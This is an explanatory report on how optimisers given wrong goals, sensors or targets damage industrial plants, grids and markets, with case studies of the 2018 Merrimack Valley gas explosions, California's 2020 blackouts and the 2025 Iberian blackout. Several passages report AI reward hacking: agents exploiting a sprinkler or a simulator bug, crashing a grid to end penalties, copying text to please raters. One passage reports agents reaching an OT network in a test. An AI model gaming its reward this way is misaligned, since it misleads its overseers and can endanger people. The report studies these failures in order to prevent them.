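# How misconfigured optimisers reach live control systems, and why safeguards fail to stop them

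## Control loops, optimisers and the layers that protect a plant

Refineries, power grids, gas pipelines, waterworks and dams run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure a temperature, pressure or water level, and computers compare the reading with a target and adjust valves and motors to reduce the difference. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office systems that handle email and invoices. Many plants also run an optimiser on top of the simplest controllers. An optimiser is software that chooses actions to raise or lower a stated quantity, such as output or fuel cost. That quantity, together with the limits the operators set, is the optimiser's objective.

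An optimiser that works as designed can still wreck the process if someone gives it the wrong goal or connects it to the wrong system. The damage depends on how commands travel through the plant and which safeguards can stop a bad command before a vessel bursts.

### One signal round a loop

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant want to keep the level in a five-metre-tall solvent tank at three metres. That target is the setpoint. The reactor downstream draws more solvent and the level falls to 2.8 metres. A sensor converts the level into an electric current, by convention 4 milliamps for empty and 20 for full, so it sends 12.96 milliamps. The controller converts the current back into metres, subtracts the result from the setpoint and gets an error of 0.2 metres. If its gain is 50 percentage points of valve opening per metre, it commands the inlet valve to open by another 10 points. More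 solvent flows in, the level and the current rise, and the controller calculates a smaller error on the next pass round the loop.

The 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the general form of a closed control loop, in which a sensor measures the process, a controller computes a response, an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) acts on the process, and the sensor measures again. In an open loop, the output follows fixed settings whatever the process does, and in manual mode people control the process entirely.

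Most industrial controllers compute the valve command with a three-term rule known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Here e is the error, u is the command to the valve, and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The second term matters most for accidents. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.8 metres. The error never reaches zero, so the accumulated error keeps growing, and the valve opens fully and stays open while solvent overflows the tank. Only the sensor has failed, but the controller has no other information about the tank.

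One control loop can also set the setpoint of another loop below it. Software at a higher level can therefore change the tank's level without operating the valve directly. If it changes the setpoint from 3 to 4.5, the loop below fills the tank to 4.5. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

### From the valve to the business network

The controller in the example would usually be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that drives valves, pumps and motors. Operators monitor and control equipment spread over a region, as in a water or gas network, through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In NIST's example, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints. A refinery or power station on a single site more often uses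 a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers.

Engineers sort all this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. The equipment descriptions below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies.

| Level | What sits there | How it can change the process |
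|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors, breakers | Acts on it physically |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Commands the actuators |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Sends setpoints and commands to Level 1 |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production management and data archives | Sends schedules and targets down through Level 2 |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | No direct route, if the plant follows NIST's advice |

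A supervisory optimiser usually runs at Level 2 or 3, where it can write setpoints and use data from the whole site.

The last row of the table describes a rule that a plant can break. NIST advises firewall settings that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0, but the plant has to configure and maintain them. The same NIST guide also describes a newer layout for internet-connected industrial equipment, in which business software routinely issues control commands and a middle tier, which may run in the cloud, forwards them to the devices. A plant built that way has a legitimate route from its business software to its physical equipment. The controller at the end of that route is not much of an obstacle either, because sending it a write command is easy, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

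### Kinds of optimiser

The PID controller on the solvent tank is about the simplest thing that fits the definition. It holds one number at a target using a fixed rule. Some regulators are simpler still, with a spring and a diaphragm in a gas main and no software. These regulators are not strictly optimisers, but they also hold a quantity at a target, and they fail in the same way when the pressure they sense is not the pressure that matters.

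Model predictive control, common in refineries and chemical plants, adds foresight. The controller carries a mathematical model of the process. At each step it searches for the series of moves that gives the lowest total cost over the next stretch of time, for instance

minimise Σ (yₖ − r)² + λ·(Δuₖ)², with every yₖ and uₖ inside its limits,

where yₖ is the predicted measurement at step k, r is the setpoint, Δuₖ is the change in the command, and λ sets the price of moving the valves about. The controller carries out only the first move, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again. Because it can plan right up to a limit, engineers often use it to run a plant closer to its constraints than a person would dare. An error in a constraint then matters a good deal more than it would under a cautious human operator.

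Electricity markets solve a related problem on a larger scale. A dispatch solver takes the generators' offers and finds the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand without overloading any line, typically every five minutes in US wholesale markets. The solver has no learning component. If someone enters a wrong line rating, it calculates the cheapest plan using that wrong limit.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and a training program adjusts the control rule, called a policy, to collect as much reward as it can over time. Training usually takes place in a simulator or on recorded data. The resulting policy is often a neural network, and its owners can test how it behaves but cannot work that out by reading the network. Similar trained software is moving towards decisions with physical consequences. *Turn it off and on again, but for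 critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent, trained on 14 days of network traffic, that reads six packet counts and decides whether to reboot a live process.

A language-model agent takes its goal as a sentence, so its objective is only as precise as that sentence, and it works towards the goal by calling other programs. According to CISA, developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same request can produce different answers. CISA places language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, working on data exported from the plant, with other machine learning at Levels 0 to 3, and it advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Practice is looser than this guidance. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that suppliers now embed AI in SCADA and distributed control systems, and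 that well-meaning employees sometimes try public chatbots to improve a control system's performance. AI agents can already navigate such networks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports an attack test in an isolated laboratory in which AI models got from a breach at the perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

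### The layers of protection

Plant designers assume that normal control will sometimes fail, so they put several defences behind it. On the solvent tank, the first might be an alarm at four metres. An alarm alerts an operator but does not itself change the process, so *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve the operator moves as parts of one protective function.

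The operator is the weak part. HSE's technical guidance on control systems assumes that even in a well-designed system, a person fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. It allows a rate of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A serious upset makes failure more likely because it can set off alarms faster than anyone can read them. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* notes that safety practitioners struggle to decide how much credit, if any, to give an alarm, because the response is manual.

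Automatic rules are the next layer. HSE distinguishes a trip, which detects that the process has passed a safe limit and acts to bring it back, from an interlock, which blocks a dangerous action. In ordinary usage, "interlock" covers both. If a trip shuts the inlet valve at 4.5 metres, the valve should stay shut until a person resets the trip. An interlock that prevents the inlet pump from starting while the drain is open releases automatically once the drain closes. Plants often program these rules into the same PLC that runs normal control, where they may depend on the same sensor. If that sensor sticks at 2.8 metres, the trip won't activate even when the level passes 4.5 metres.

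A safety instrumented system is meant to address that weakness. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the process can stay without causing harm. Course slides from Purdue University show a pressure vessel with one transmitter and valve for normal control and a second pair for safety, and call the safety system the "last line of defense". NIST adds that designers used to keep these systems physically separate from everything else, while some modern ones exchange data with the control system or come in the same box from the same supplier. Switching off is not always enough to reach a safe state. HSE points out that some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that stops a reaction, and that these measures depend heavily on power and other utilities.

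The last layer consists of passive physical devices. A relief valve opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring, and a rupture disc is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. A spillway carries water past a dam once the reservoir reaches its lip, and a bund is a wall round a tank that catches a spill. Network commands cannot reach these devices, though they can reach a spillway's gates if those are motorised. Passive devices can still fail. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives published failure rates for relief valves that range from one in ten demands to one in 100,000, depending considerably on what flows through them.

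Safety engineers estimate the remaining risk by multiplying together the chances that each layer fails, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. The risk also depends on how often the layers have to act. HSE treats a safety system as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year, and it wants designers to allow for faults in ordinary control that raise that rate. An optimiser that learns to run a plant very close to its limits could trigger the safety system far more often than its designers assumed, even if no component has broken.

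The protective layers respond to physical thresholds, and none of them checks whether the optimiser's objective makes sense. An optimiser can drain a reservoir to its lowest permitted level the week before a drought without tripping any of them. When a layer does work, the plant often stops, which protects the equipment and the people nearby but leaves customers without gas or electricity.

### Wrong-objective deployment

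Wrong-objective deployment means putting an optimiser into live service with a goal, a measurement or a piece of target equipment that its operators did not intend. It takes three forms, here with an invented example of each:

- Wrong goal: a water company tells its pumping software to cut the electricity bill, forgets to set a minimum pressure, and the pumps stop at the evening peak.
- Wrong measurement: a fitter leaves a reactor's temperature sensor hanging in the open air, and the controller keeps adding heat.
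- Wrong equipment: an engineer tries out a scheduling program on what she takes to be a simulator, and the network address belongs to the working plant.

The forms need different remedies, because rewriting the objective would not fix the reactor's problem and a perfect sensor would not have prevented the water company's. They can also occur together, since a program connected to the wrong plant will usually have the wrong limits too.

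Most real cases involve conventional controllers in physical plants, trading and office software that acted on live systems, or AI agents in computer networks. None of the widely reported ones involves what people now worry about, a learned optimiser wrecking an industrial plant through a wrong connection. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence of safety, because owners have little reason to publicise a near miss, and an investigator may well record a bad setpoint as operator error without asking what software proposed it.

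Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to corporate technology and security chiefs, predicted in a press release on 12 February that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than hackers or a natural disaster.

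Gartner's release gives no method, data or probability for this prediction, and refers clients to a longer report. It also doesn't define the event, so a twenty-minute outage at one power station and a national blackout might both count, and it would be hard to say in 2029 whether the prediction had come true. Gartner (2021) had similarly predicted that by 2025 attackers would have turned operational technology into a weapon that harms or kills people.

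In the scenario Gartner describes in its 2026 release, a predictive model on a power grid mistakes ordinary demand for instability and triggers the disconnection of whole regions. The mechanism is intelligible, but it requires someone to have connected the model's output to the equipment that opens the breakers, and the release doesn't discuss that step. The scenario is therefore a reason to examine how such connections are made, but the release provides no basis for estimating how likely the shutdown is.

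## How an optimiser comes to pursue the wrong objective

An optimiser mostly ends up with the wrong objective through a small mistake, such as an engineer typing a plus instead of a minus or ranking two demands in the wrong order. Occasionally nobody makes a mistake, but each machine on a network has an objective that is reasonable for that machine and harmful to the network as a whole. The rest of the software usually keeps working, so operators see a system that runs smoothly and reports no errors while it pursues the wrong objective.

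### A sensor that has lost touch with the process

Suppose a control loop heats water to a setpoint of 60 °C. A fitter pulls the temperature sensor out of the pipe and leaves it, still wired up, in a room at 20 °C. The controller now calculates an error of 40 degrees. Its proportional gain is 1% of heater output per degree and its integral gain is 0.1% per degree per minute. If the accumulated error starts at zero, the output after t minutes is

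u(t) = 1 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 × t = 40 + 4t per cent.

The heater output starts at 40%, climbs by 4 points a minute and reaches full power after 15 minutes. It then stays there, as with the stuck level sensor on the solvent tank. A loop that was already running reaches full power sooner. If the accumulated term stood at 30% when the fitter removed the sensor, the output jumps to 70% and reaches full power in seven and a half minutes.

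The heater may stay at full power even after the sensor is put back. Unless the programmer capped it, the accumulated term keeps growing after the heater reaches full power, and in the first version of the example it stands at 240% after an hour. If the water is then at 80 °C and stays there, the proportional term subtracts 20 points and the accumulated term falls by only 2 points a minute, so the heater would run at full power for another hour despite the correct reading. Engineers call this integral windup, and most commercial controllers include a cap against it.

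A cut wire is easier to detect than a misplaced sensor. On the 4-to-20 milliamp scale, a broken circuit gives no current, which a controller can recognise as a fault, but a misplaced sensor still sends a reading within the valid range. In 2018, for example, gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts were measuring pressure in a disconnected pipe. In 2005, loose level gauges at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri read low while the pumps overfilled it.

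Learned controllers carry an extra danger because training can steer the policy towards whatever conditions produce the false reading. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a toy version in which an agent moves about a grid and earns reward for watering tomatoes. One square holds a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, and the agent collects reward there while the plants stay dry. The equivalent in a building would be a policy that cools the corner where the thermostat hangs and leaves the rest of the room hot.

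### A reversed sign

A maintenance crew can reverse a loop by replacing a valve that opens on a rising signal with one that closes on it, and leaving the controller's settings alone. Every correction then pushes the wrong way. How fast this goes bad depends on the process. Take one that obeys

10 · dx/dt = −x + 2u,

where x is the temperature's departure from its steady value, u is the change in the heater's output and time is in minutes. The 10 is the time constant, which sets how slowly the process responds, and the 2 is its gain, the number of degrees that one extra point of heat eventually adds. A controller with a gain of 1.5 should apply u = −1.5x, which gives

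dx/dt = (−x − 3x)/10 = −0.4x.

Departures shrink at a rate of 0.4 per minute and halve in under two minutes. With the sign reversed, u = +1.5x and

dx/dt = (−x + 3x)/10 = +0.2x.

Departures now grow at 0.2 per minute, doubling about every 3.5 minutes. A half-degree disturbance reaches 4 degrees in a little over ten minutes and 16 degrees in about seventeen. Growth continues at this rate until the valve reaches the end of its travel. The process tends to settle on its own, so departures grow more slowly under the reversed controller than they decay under the correct one.

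That tendency can also hide the fault. With a controller gain of 0.3 instead of 1.5, the reversed loop still settles, at a rate of 0.04 per minute, and just looks sluggish. It would run away only if someone raised the gain above 0.5 to speed up the response.

The best-known case of a reversed sign in machine learning comes from an OpenAI research project and involved no physical equipment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how the researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its prediction served as the reward. Another term, the KL penalty, lowered the reward when the text strayed too far from the original model's ordinary English.

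A bug introduced in a rewrite of the code then flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards a negative tone while keeping its output close to natural language. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only when training had finished.

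The episode showed that a reversed objective need not look like a malfunction. The part of the objective that kept the text fluent still worked, so the model produced what the paper calls "maximally bad output" instead of obvious nonsense. The researchers suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production, so that a rater who saw such output could halt the training.

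Bad data can have a similar effect to bad code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on a current reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Researchers trained the reward model further on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area, and its preferences reversed in seven other areas that the new data did not cover. A code review would not have found the reversal, because the code was correct.

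### Missing limits and misjudged weights

An optimiser is not penalised for effects that its objective leaves out. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) trains a heating and cooling agent with a reward based on comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. The comfort term is zero whenever the building is empty, whatever the temperature. This is sensible for saving energy at night, but it also means the term is the same for an empty building at 15 °C and for one cold enough to freeze the pipes, so the owner needs to set a separate minimum temperature.

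Penalties can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong objective. On a simulated power grid, a designer might subtract points at every step for energy lost in the lines. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that an agent facing mostly negative rewards may learn to crash the grid early, because a collapse ends the run and stops the penalties. If the agent loses one point per step and a collapse carries no penalty, a blackout at step three scores −3, while a hundred steps of steady supply score −100. The researchers kept their reward mostly positive to avoid this risk, and do not report an agent that crashed the grid for this reason.

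A subtler error is to include the right terms in the wrong proportion. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what that does to the heating of a simulated 192-square-metre house in Brussels. Every 15 minutes a controller sets the power of a heat pump so as to maximise

r = −ℓ − w·c,

where ℓ is the energy used, scaled to be of order one, c is the number of degrees by which the house is outside its comfort band, and w is the weight on comfort. The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, and ran a model predictive controller, each at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. They also built versions that treated comfort as a hard limit. The results below are averages over three 14-day tests, with discomfort in kelvin-hours (one degree outside the band for one hour).

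| Controller in Liebeskind and colleagues | Weight on comfort | Energy, kWh per m² | Discomfort, kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heating at all | lowest tested | 0 | 2,390 |
| Conventional proportional-integral controller | none | 2.50 | 59 |
| Model predictive control | 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 2 | 2.11 | 13 |
| Model predictive control, hard limit | 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
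| Reinforcement learning (SAC), hard limit | up to 100 | 2.81 | 7.5 |

At the lowest weights, leaving the heat pump off gives the best score, even though the house then averages about 7 degrees outside its comfort band for a fortnight. Over the 14 days, the energy needed to keep the house comfortable reduces the reward by about 104. At a weight of 0.02, never heating reduces it by only about 48 (0.02 × 2,390). At a weight of 0.2, never heating would reduce it by 478, so the controllers heat normally. One misplaced decimal point, the sort of slip Gartner's analyst had in mind, is therefore enough to switch off the heating.

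Choosing a more sophisticated algorithm would not have helped much. At a weight of 2, the three methods differed by at most 2% in energy use, while switching from a weighted penalty to a hard limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%. No controller could obey the hard limit at every moment, because the house has no cooling and a test can begin outside the band. In practice, both methods implemented the limit as a very large weight.

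The figures come from one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, and the researchers varied the weight on purpose, so the results show how much harm such an error does but not how often engineers make it. The error is probably easy to make. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 different reward structures, with weights that researchers had chosen by trial. *Building2Building* (2026), a set of test tasks for building control, adds that the scale of the energy term depends on the equipment and the type of building. Because the same weight can therefore have a very different effect in another building, the benchmark rescales each term against a baseline controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to remove a requirement from the reward and enforce it outside the agent, so that the agent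 cannot sacrifice it for a higher reward, whatever the weights.

### Wrong priorities in California's power market

Market software can go wrong in the same way. During a heatwave in August 2020, California's grid operator, CAISO, ordered utilities to cut off about 1,000 megawatts of customer demand on the evening of 14 August and about 500 the next evening, the first such cuts it had ordered since 2001. Meanwhile, power was leaving the state under export schedules that the market software had approved.

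The day before delivery, CAISO runs an auction in which utilities and exporters bid for power. Utilities may bid for less than they'll need, and on those two days they bought about 95% of forecast evening peak demand. Traders can also place "virtual" bids, which pay out on price differences and are not backed by a power station. The auction can therefore accept more exports than the real generators can support. A later step, residual unit commitment, is meant to catch this by checking the result against CAISO's own forecast.

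In August 2020 that check failed. It was approving exports that had no physical supply behind them, according to CAISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), which its independent market monitors wrote. In *CEO Report*, CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2021), attributed the failure to a "scheduling priority enhancement" from several years earlier. He wrote that the change had inadvertently left the check unable to detect the effects of low bids and virtual trades under stress.

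The ranking of claims made things worse. When supply runs short, a market solver cuts the claims with the lowest penalty prices first. Exports without dedicated capacity ranked below Californian demand in the day-ahead auction, but those that cleared it ranked above Californian demand in the real-time market. The CAISO monitors found that close to 3,000 megawatts of exports held this higher rank in each of the three hours when customers lost power.

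CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis*, written with two state agencies, found no single root cause for the blackouts, although exports were several times larger than the cuts. The final analysis confirmed those findings, according to the notice that announced it, CAISO's *Final Root Cause Analysis of the August 2020 Outages Posted* (2021). Utility Dive's summary of the final analysis put extreme heat and outdated planning targets first, and added that some market practices made the shortage worse. Large gas-fired units also failed suddenly on both days. Cancelling the exports would not have kept all of that power in California, because some imports could flow only while exports moved the other way. According to Mainzer, real-time purchases covered most of the day-ahead shortfall.

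The market software solves its problem twice, first in a scheduling run, which decides quantities, and then in a pricing run. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020) lists two small changes that repaired the fault from 5 September. The commitment check would use schedules from the scheduling run instead of the pricing run, and exporters could carry into real time only the quantities that the check had approved. Over the next three days, the check removed nearly all the export schedules in most of the evening hours. Exporters successfully resubmitted more than half of them, but at a lower priority than Californian demand, and total exports still fell by as much as 1,500 megawatts. California got through another heatwave that weekend without cutting off anyone's power. The monitors say the changes played a key role, alongside other measures.

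### A local goal against the system's need

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, many machines followed their voltage settings, but their combined effect was wrong for the grid. Besides the real power that runs motors and lamps, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. A plant lowers the local voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power, so it can regulate voltage by adjusting its reactive power to what the grid needs.

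Most renewable plants in Spain held a fixed power factor, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. This means that their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to real power, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a solar farm producing 100 megawatts absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output drops to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10, and the local voltage rises. If the voltage was already too high, the farm has made it worse while meeting its power-factor target perfectly. EPRI notes that rules had for many years required the plants to be capable of controlling voltage, but the capability was "not used".

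According to the trade publication Digital Substation, large renewable plants began to disconnect themselves on the day of the blackout because the voltage was too high. More than 700 megawatts of solar generation dropped out in the Badajoz region in a single event, and nearly 1,000 more followed across five provinces within two seconds. A plant that disconnects also stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for those that remain. Once the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network passed 435 kilovolts, the disconnections caused further disconnections. Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, automatic load shedding failed to stop the collapse, and the blackout was complete by 12:33:29.

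Fixed power factor was one of many contributors to the 2025 Iberian blackout. A 49-member panel that investigated for ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blamed its combination with oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing practices in regulating voltage, rapid drops in output and uneven capacity to stabilise the system. *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that the panel singled out the system's inability to control overvoltage as a "key" factor. According to pv magazine, gaps in the data prevented the panel from establishing why some plants disconnected, and the panel recommends moving from fixed power factor to active voltage control.

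The error was in the choice of target, and it became dangerous only when a large share of the country's generation used the same one. No plant owner could have found it by inspecting a single plant, because each controller held its target.

### Wrong objective or poor control

An optimiser can also have the right objective and fail to achieve it. The Brussels house is an example. On the paper's figures, heating the house gives a better total score than leaving it cold at any weight above about 0.043. Yet the model predictive controller left the heat pump off at a weight of 0.07, where the cold house scored about 168 and a warm one would have scored about 104 (lower is better). Liebeskind and colleagues point to the controller's 24-hour planning horizon, which limits how far ahead it can trade energy against comfort. A longer horizon might have fixed this, but it would not have led the controller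 to heat the house at a weight of 0.02, where leaving it cold gives the better score.

Engineers who confuse the two problems can make matters worse, because the usual fix for poor control is a stronger or better-tuned controller. In the reversed loop above, doubling the controller's gain to 3 raises the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.5 per minute, so departures double in about 1.4 minutes.

Poor control lowers the optimiser's own score, but with a wrong objective the score looks good while the plant or the product gets worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. OpenAI's 2019 project had this problem too, apart from its sign error. It measured success by human preference, and raters preferred its model's article summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on one collection and 84% on another.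 But the model was copying whole sentences out of the articles, 71% of the time on the first collection and 98% on the second. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* concludes that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

Sometimes the reward is reasonable and the fault is in the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from simulators with bugs or missing constraints that let an agent skip the task. Developers fix the first by changing what they reward and the second by repairing the simulator. According to the paper, the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. The distinction matters to a plant operator because it affects where to look for the fault. A policy that exploits a simulator bug can score well in simulation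 and fail on the real equipment, where the bug does not exist.

Separate logging works only if it uses a different instrument. In the heating loop, a chart of the controller's own data would show a steady 20 °C and a heater at full power, which looks like a heater that is too weak. A second thermometer in the water would show the temperature passing 60 °C and still rising.

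## The 2018 Merrimack Valley explosions: regulators sensing a disconnected pipe

On the afternoon of 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions broke out in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, north of Boston. The local gas company, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, was replacing an old iron main. After a crew disconnected that main from the network, the pressure regulators at one station were still measuring the pressure inside it. The regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into pipes that fed household stoves and boilers.

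The regulators were mechanical, and the accident involved no AI or optimising software. The accident is still the clearest physical case of working controllers attached to the wrong network, because the regulators measured one set of pipes while feeding another. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, reconstructed the day almost minute by minute. The account below mostly follows its report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

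### How the regulators came to open

The network dated from the early 1900s and ran at low pressure. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) to 12 inches of water column, or about 0.5 psig. Appliances burned the gas at nearly the same pressure, so the houses had no regulators. A fault at one station in a low-pressure network can therefore affect every customer, whereas a high-pressure network has a regulator at each customer's meter, which makes a fault in the main unlikely to harm many homes at once.

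A narrow pipe called a sensing line connects the main to each regulator, where the main's pressure typically pushes a diaphragm against a spring. The spring opens the valve wider when the pressure drops below the setpoint, and the diaphragm closes it again when the pressure rises.

In 2016 Columbia Gas began replacing the mains around South Union Street in Lawrence. It laid a new plastic main and connected it to the network, but left the Winthrop Avenue station's sensing lines on the old cast-iron main. This did no harm at first, because gas flowed freely between the two mains and kept their pressures equal. City restrictions on street works then delayed the project for more than a year. Crews came back in 2018 to connect the side streets to the plastic main and retire the cast-iron one.

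On 13 September a Columbia Gas coordinator and four workers from a contractor, Feeney Brothers, made the last connection at Salem Street, about half a mile north of the station. The project had already included 12 similar connections, but none had involved abandoning the iron main. Shortly before 4 p.m. the crew closed the valves on a small bypass pipe between the two mains, then cut the pipe.

Pressure in the isolated iron main began to fall. The Winthrop Avenue regulators responded by opening, as they would if customers were drawing more gas. The extra gas went into the live network and could not reach the iron main, so the reading stayed low and the regulators opened all the way. The water heater with its sensor lying in a cool room has the same fault. The other 13 stations presumably still had an accurate reading, but they could only stop adding gas, not remove what Winthrop Avenue had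 let in.

Within minutes, the crew saw the gauge on the plastic main climb past its expected reading, and a fitting blew off into a worker's hand. They plugged the leak, heard sirens and saw smoke rising in several directions.

Fires started by gas appliances caused most of the damage, although explosions destroyed several houses. Leonel Rondon, 18, died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, including three firefighters. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures in total, destroying at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 residents to leave. Columbia Gas cut off gas to 10,894 customers, including 2,447 outside the immediate area as a precaution. Most did not get it back until mid-December.

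### A backup that read the same pipe

At Winthrop Avenue, gas passed through two regulators in series, a "worker" that normally held the pressure and a "monitor" as a backup. If the worker had jammed open, the monitor would have sensed the rising pressure and throttled the flow. But each regulator's sensing line ran to the abandoned main, so both regulators detected falling pressure and opened. Investigators later tested the regulators and found that they worked as designed.

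This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables safeguards engineers had counted as independent. The NTSB found that the station nevertheless met the federal rules, which require a design in which no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", disables both the regulator and its overpressure protection. An industry code adds that damage to one sensing line must not disable both. The examples suggest that the drafters had physical damage near the station in mind. The Salem Street crew, working half a mile away, disconnected the pipe that the sensing lines were attached to without damaging anything at the station.

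Similar accidents had happened before. In El Paso, Texas, in 1977, a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that it was replacing, and the sensing lines were on that section. The regulators opened and overpressured more than 750 service lines in a seven-block area, though nobody died. The NTSB calls that accident "nearly identical" to the one in 2018. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, a backhoe tore off a sensing line and the regulator opened in the same way. Some pilot lights flared up and started fires, others blew out and let unburned gas escape indoors, and twelve buildings were destroyed.

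Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, had also had recent warnings. It gave investigators a list of four overpressurisations and one near miss on its networks over the previous 15 years. The latest was another common-cause failure, eight months before the explosions. In January 2018, in Longmeadow, Massachusetts, debris on the seats of both the worker and the monitor regulator raised a low-pressure network to 2 psig. The list omits an overpressurisation in Taunton, Massachusetts, that had led state regulators to fine Columbia Gas $75,000 for a violation dated February 2016.

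### From the first alarm to shutdown

NiSource monitored the network through a SCADA system from a centre in Columbus, Ohio. Staff there could see pressures but could not operate any valve in the Merrimack Valley. Federal rules did not require the centre to have remote control of the valves.

| Time | What happened, according to the NTSB |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | SCADA records a sudden rise in pressure |
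| 4:04 | First high-pressure alarm, at 15.02 inches of water column |
| 4:05 | Second alarm, at 16.94 inches |
| 4:06 | The controller in Ohio calls the on-call technician in Massachusetts |
| 4:08 | Alarm for pressure at the maximum allowed |
| 4:11 | Lawrence fire department receives its first notification |
| 4:16 | The on-call technician reports smoke and explosions |
| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue lowers the regulators' setpoints and isolates them |
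| 5:19 | A pressure gauge at a house near Salem Street reads 2.5 psi |
| 7:24 | Crews finish closing the valves that shut down the network |
| 6:27 a.m. | Columbia Gas confirms that all 14 stations are fully closed |

The station was shut down 26 minutes after the first alarm and 33 minutes after the first recorded rise in pressure. The controller called for help only two minutes after the first alarm. Most of the delay came afterwards, because the alarms showed high pressure at two monitoring points but not where it came from, and technicians had to check the stations in person to find the source. At Winthrop Avenue, one of them recognised the fault by the noise of gas rushing through the regulators. A remotely operated valve could have stopped the flow much sooner, though seven minutes had already passed before the first alarm.

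Closing the station did not remove the gas already in the pipes. Forty-nine minutes later, a Columbia Gas supervisor who had needed a police escort through the traffic measured 2.5 psi, nearly six times the normal pressure. He recommended shutting down the whole network only after taking that reading, and he then had to ask the engineering department which valves to close.

He was also the company's incident commander, so he was supposed to keep the fire departments informed while he organised the shutdown. State officials complained that Columbia Gas took too long to provide maps of the affected network. Without the maps, they evacuated people and cut the electricity over a larger area than necessary, and the resulting traffic slowed the gas technicians on their way to the stations.

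### The step missing from the work package

The crew had followed their instructions. Columbia Gas had prepared drawings and procedures for each planned job on the project, but none for moving the Winthrop Avenue sensing lines. The NTSB named the company's weak engineering management as the probable cause, since it let a crew abandon the iron main before anyone had moved the lines to the plastic one. It listed the network's inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor.

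Incomplete records were part of the problem. The field engineer who wrote the packages worked mainly from the company's digital map, which did not show sensing lines. The drawings of the stations' pipework also left them out. Paper files at the Lawrence office and books that technicians carried in their vehicles did have the information. A supervisor in the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the stations, said his staff called the old record books "our bibles". Staff were no longer supposed to have the books, but he had sometimes found them more up to date than the new drawings.

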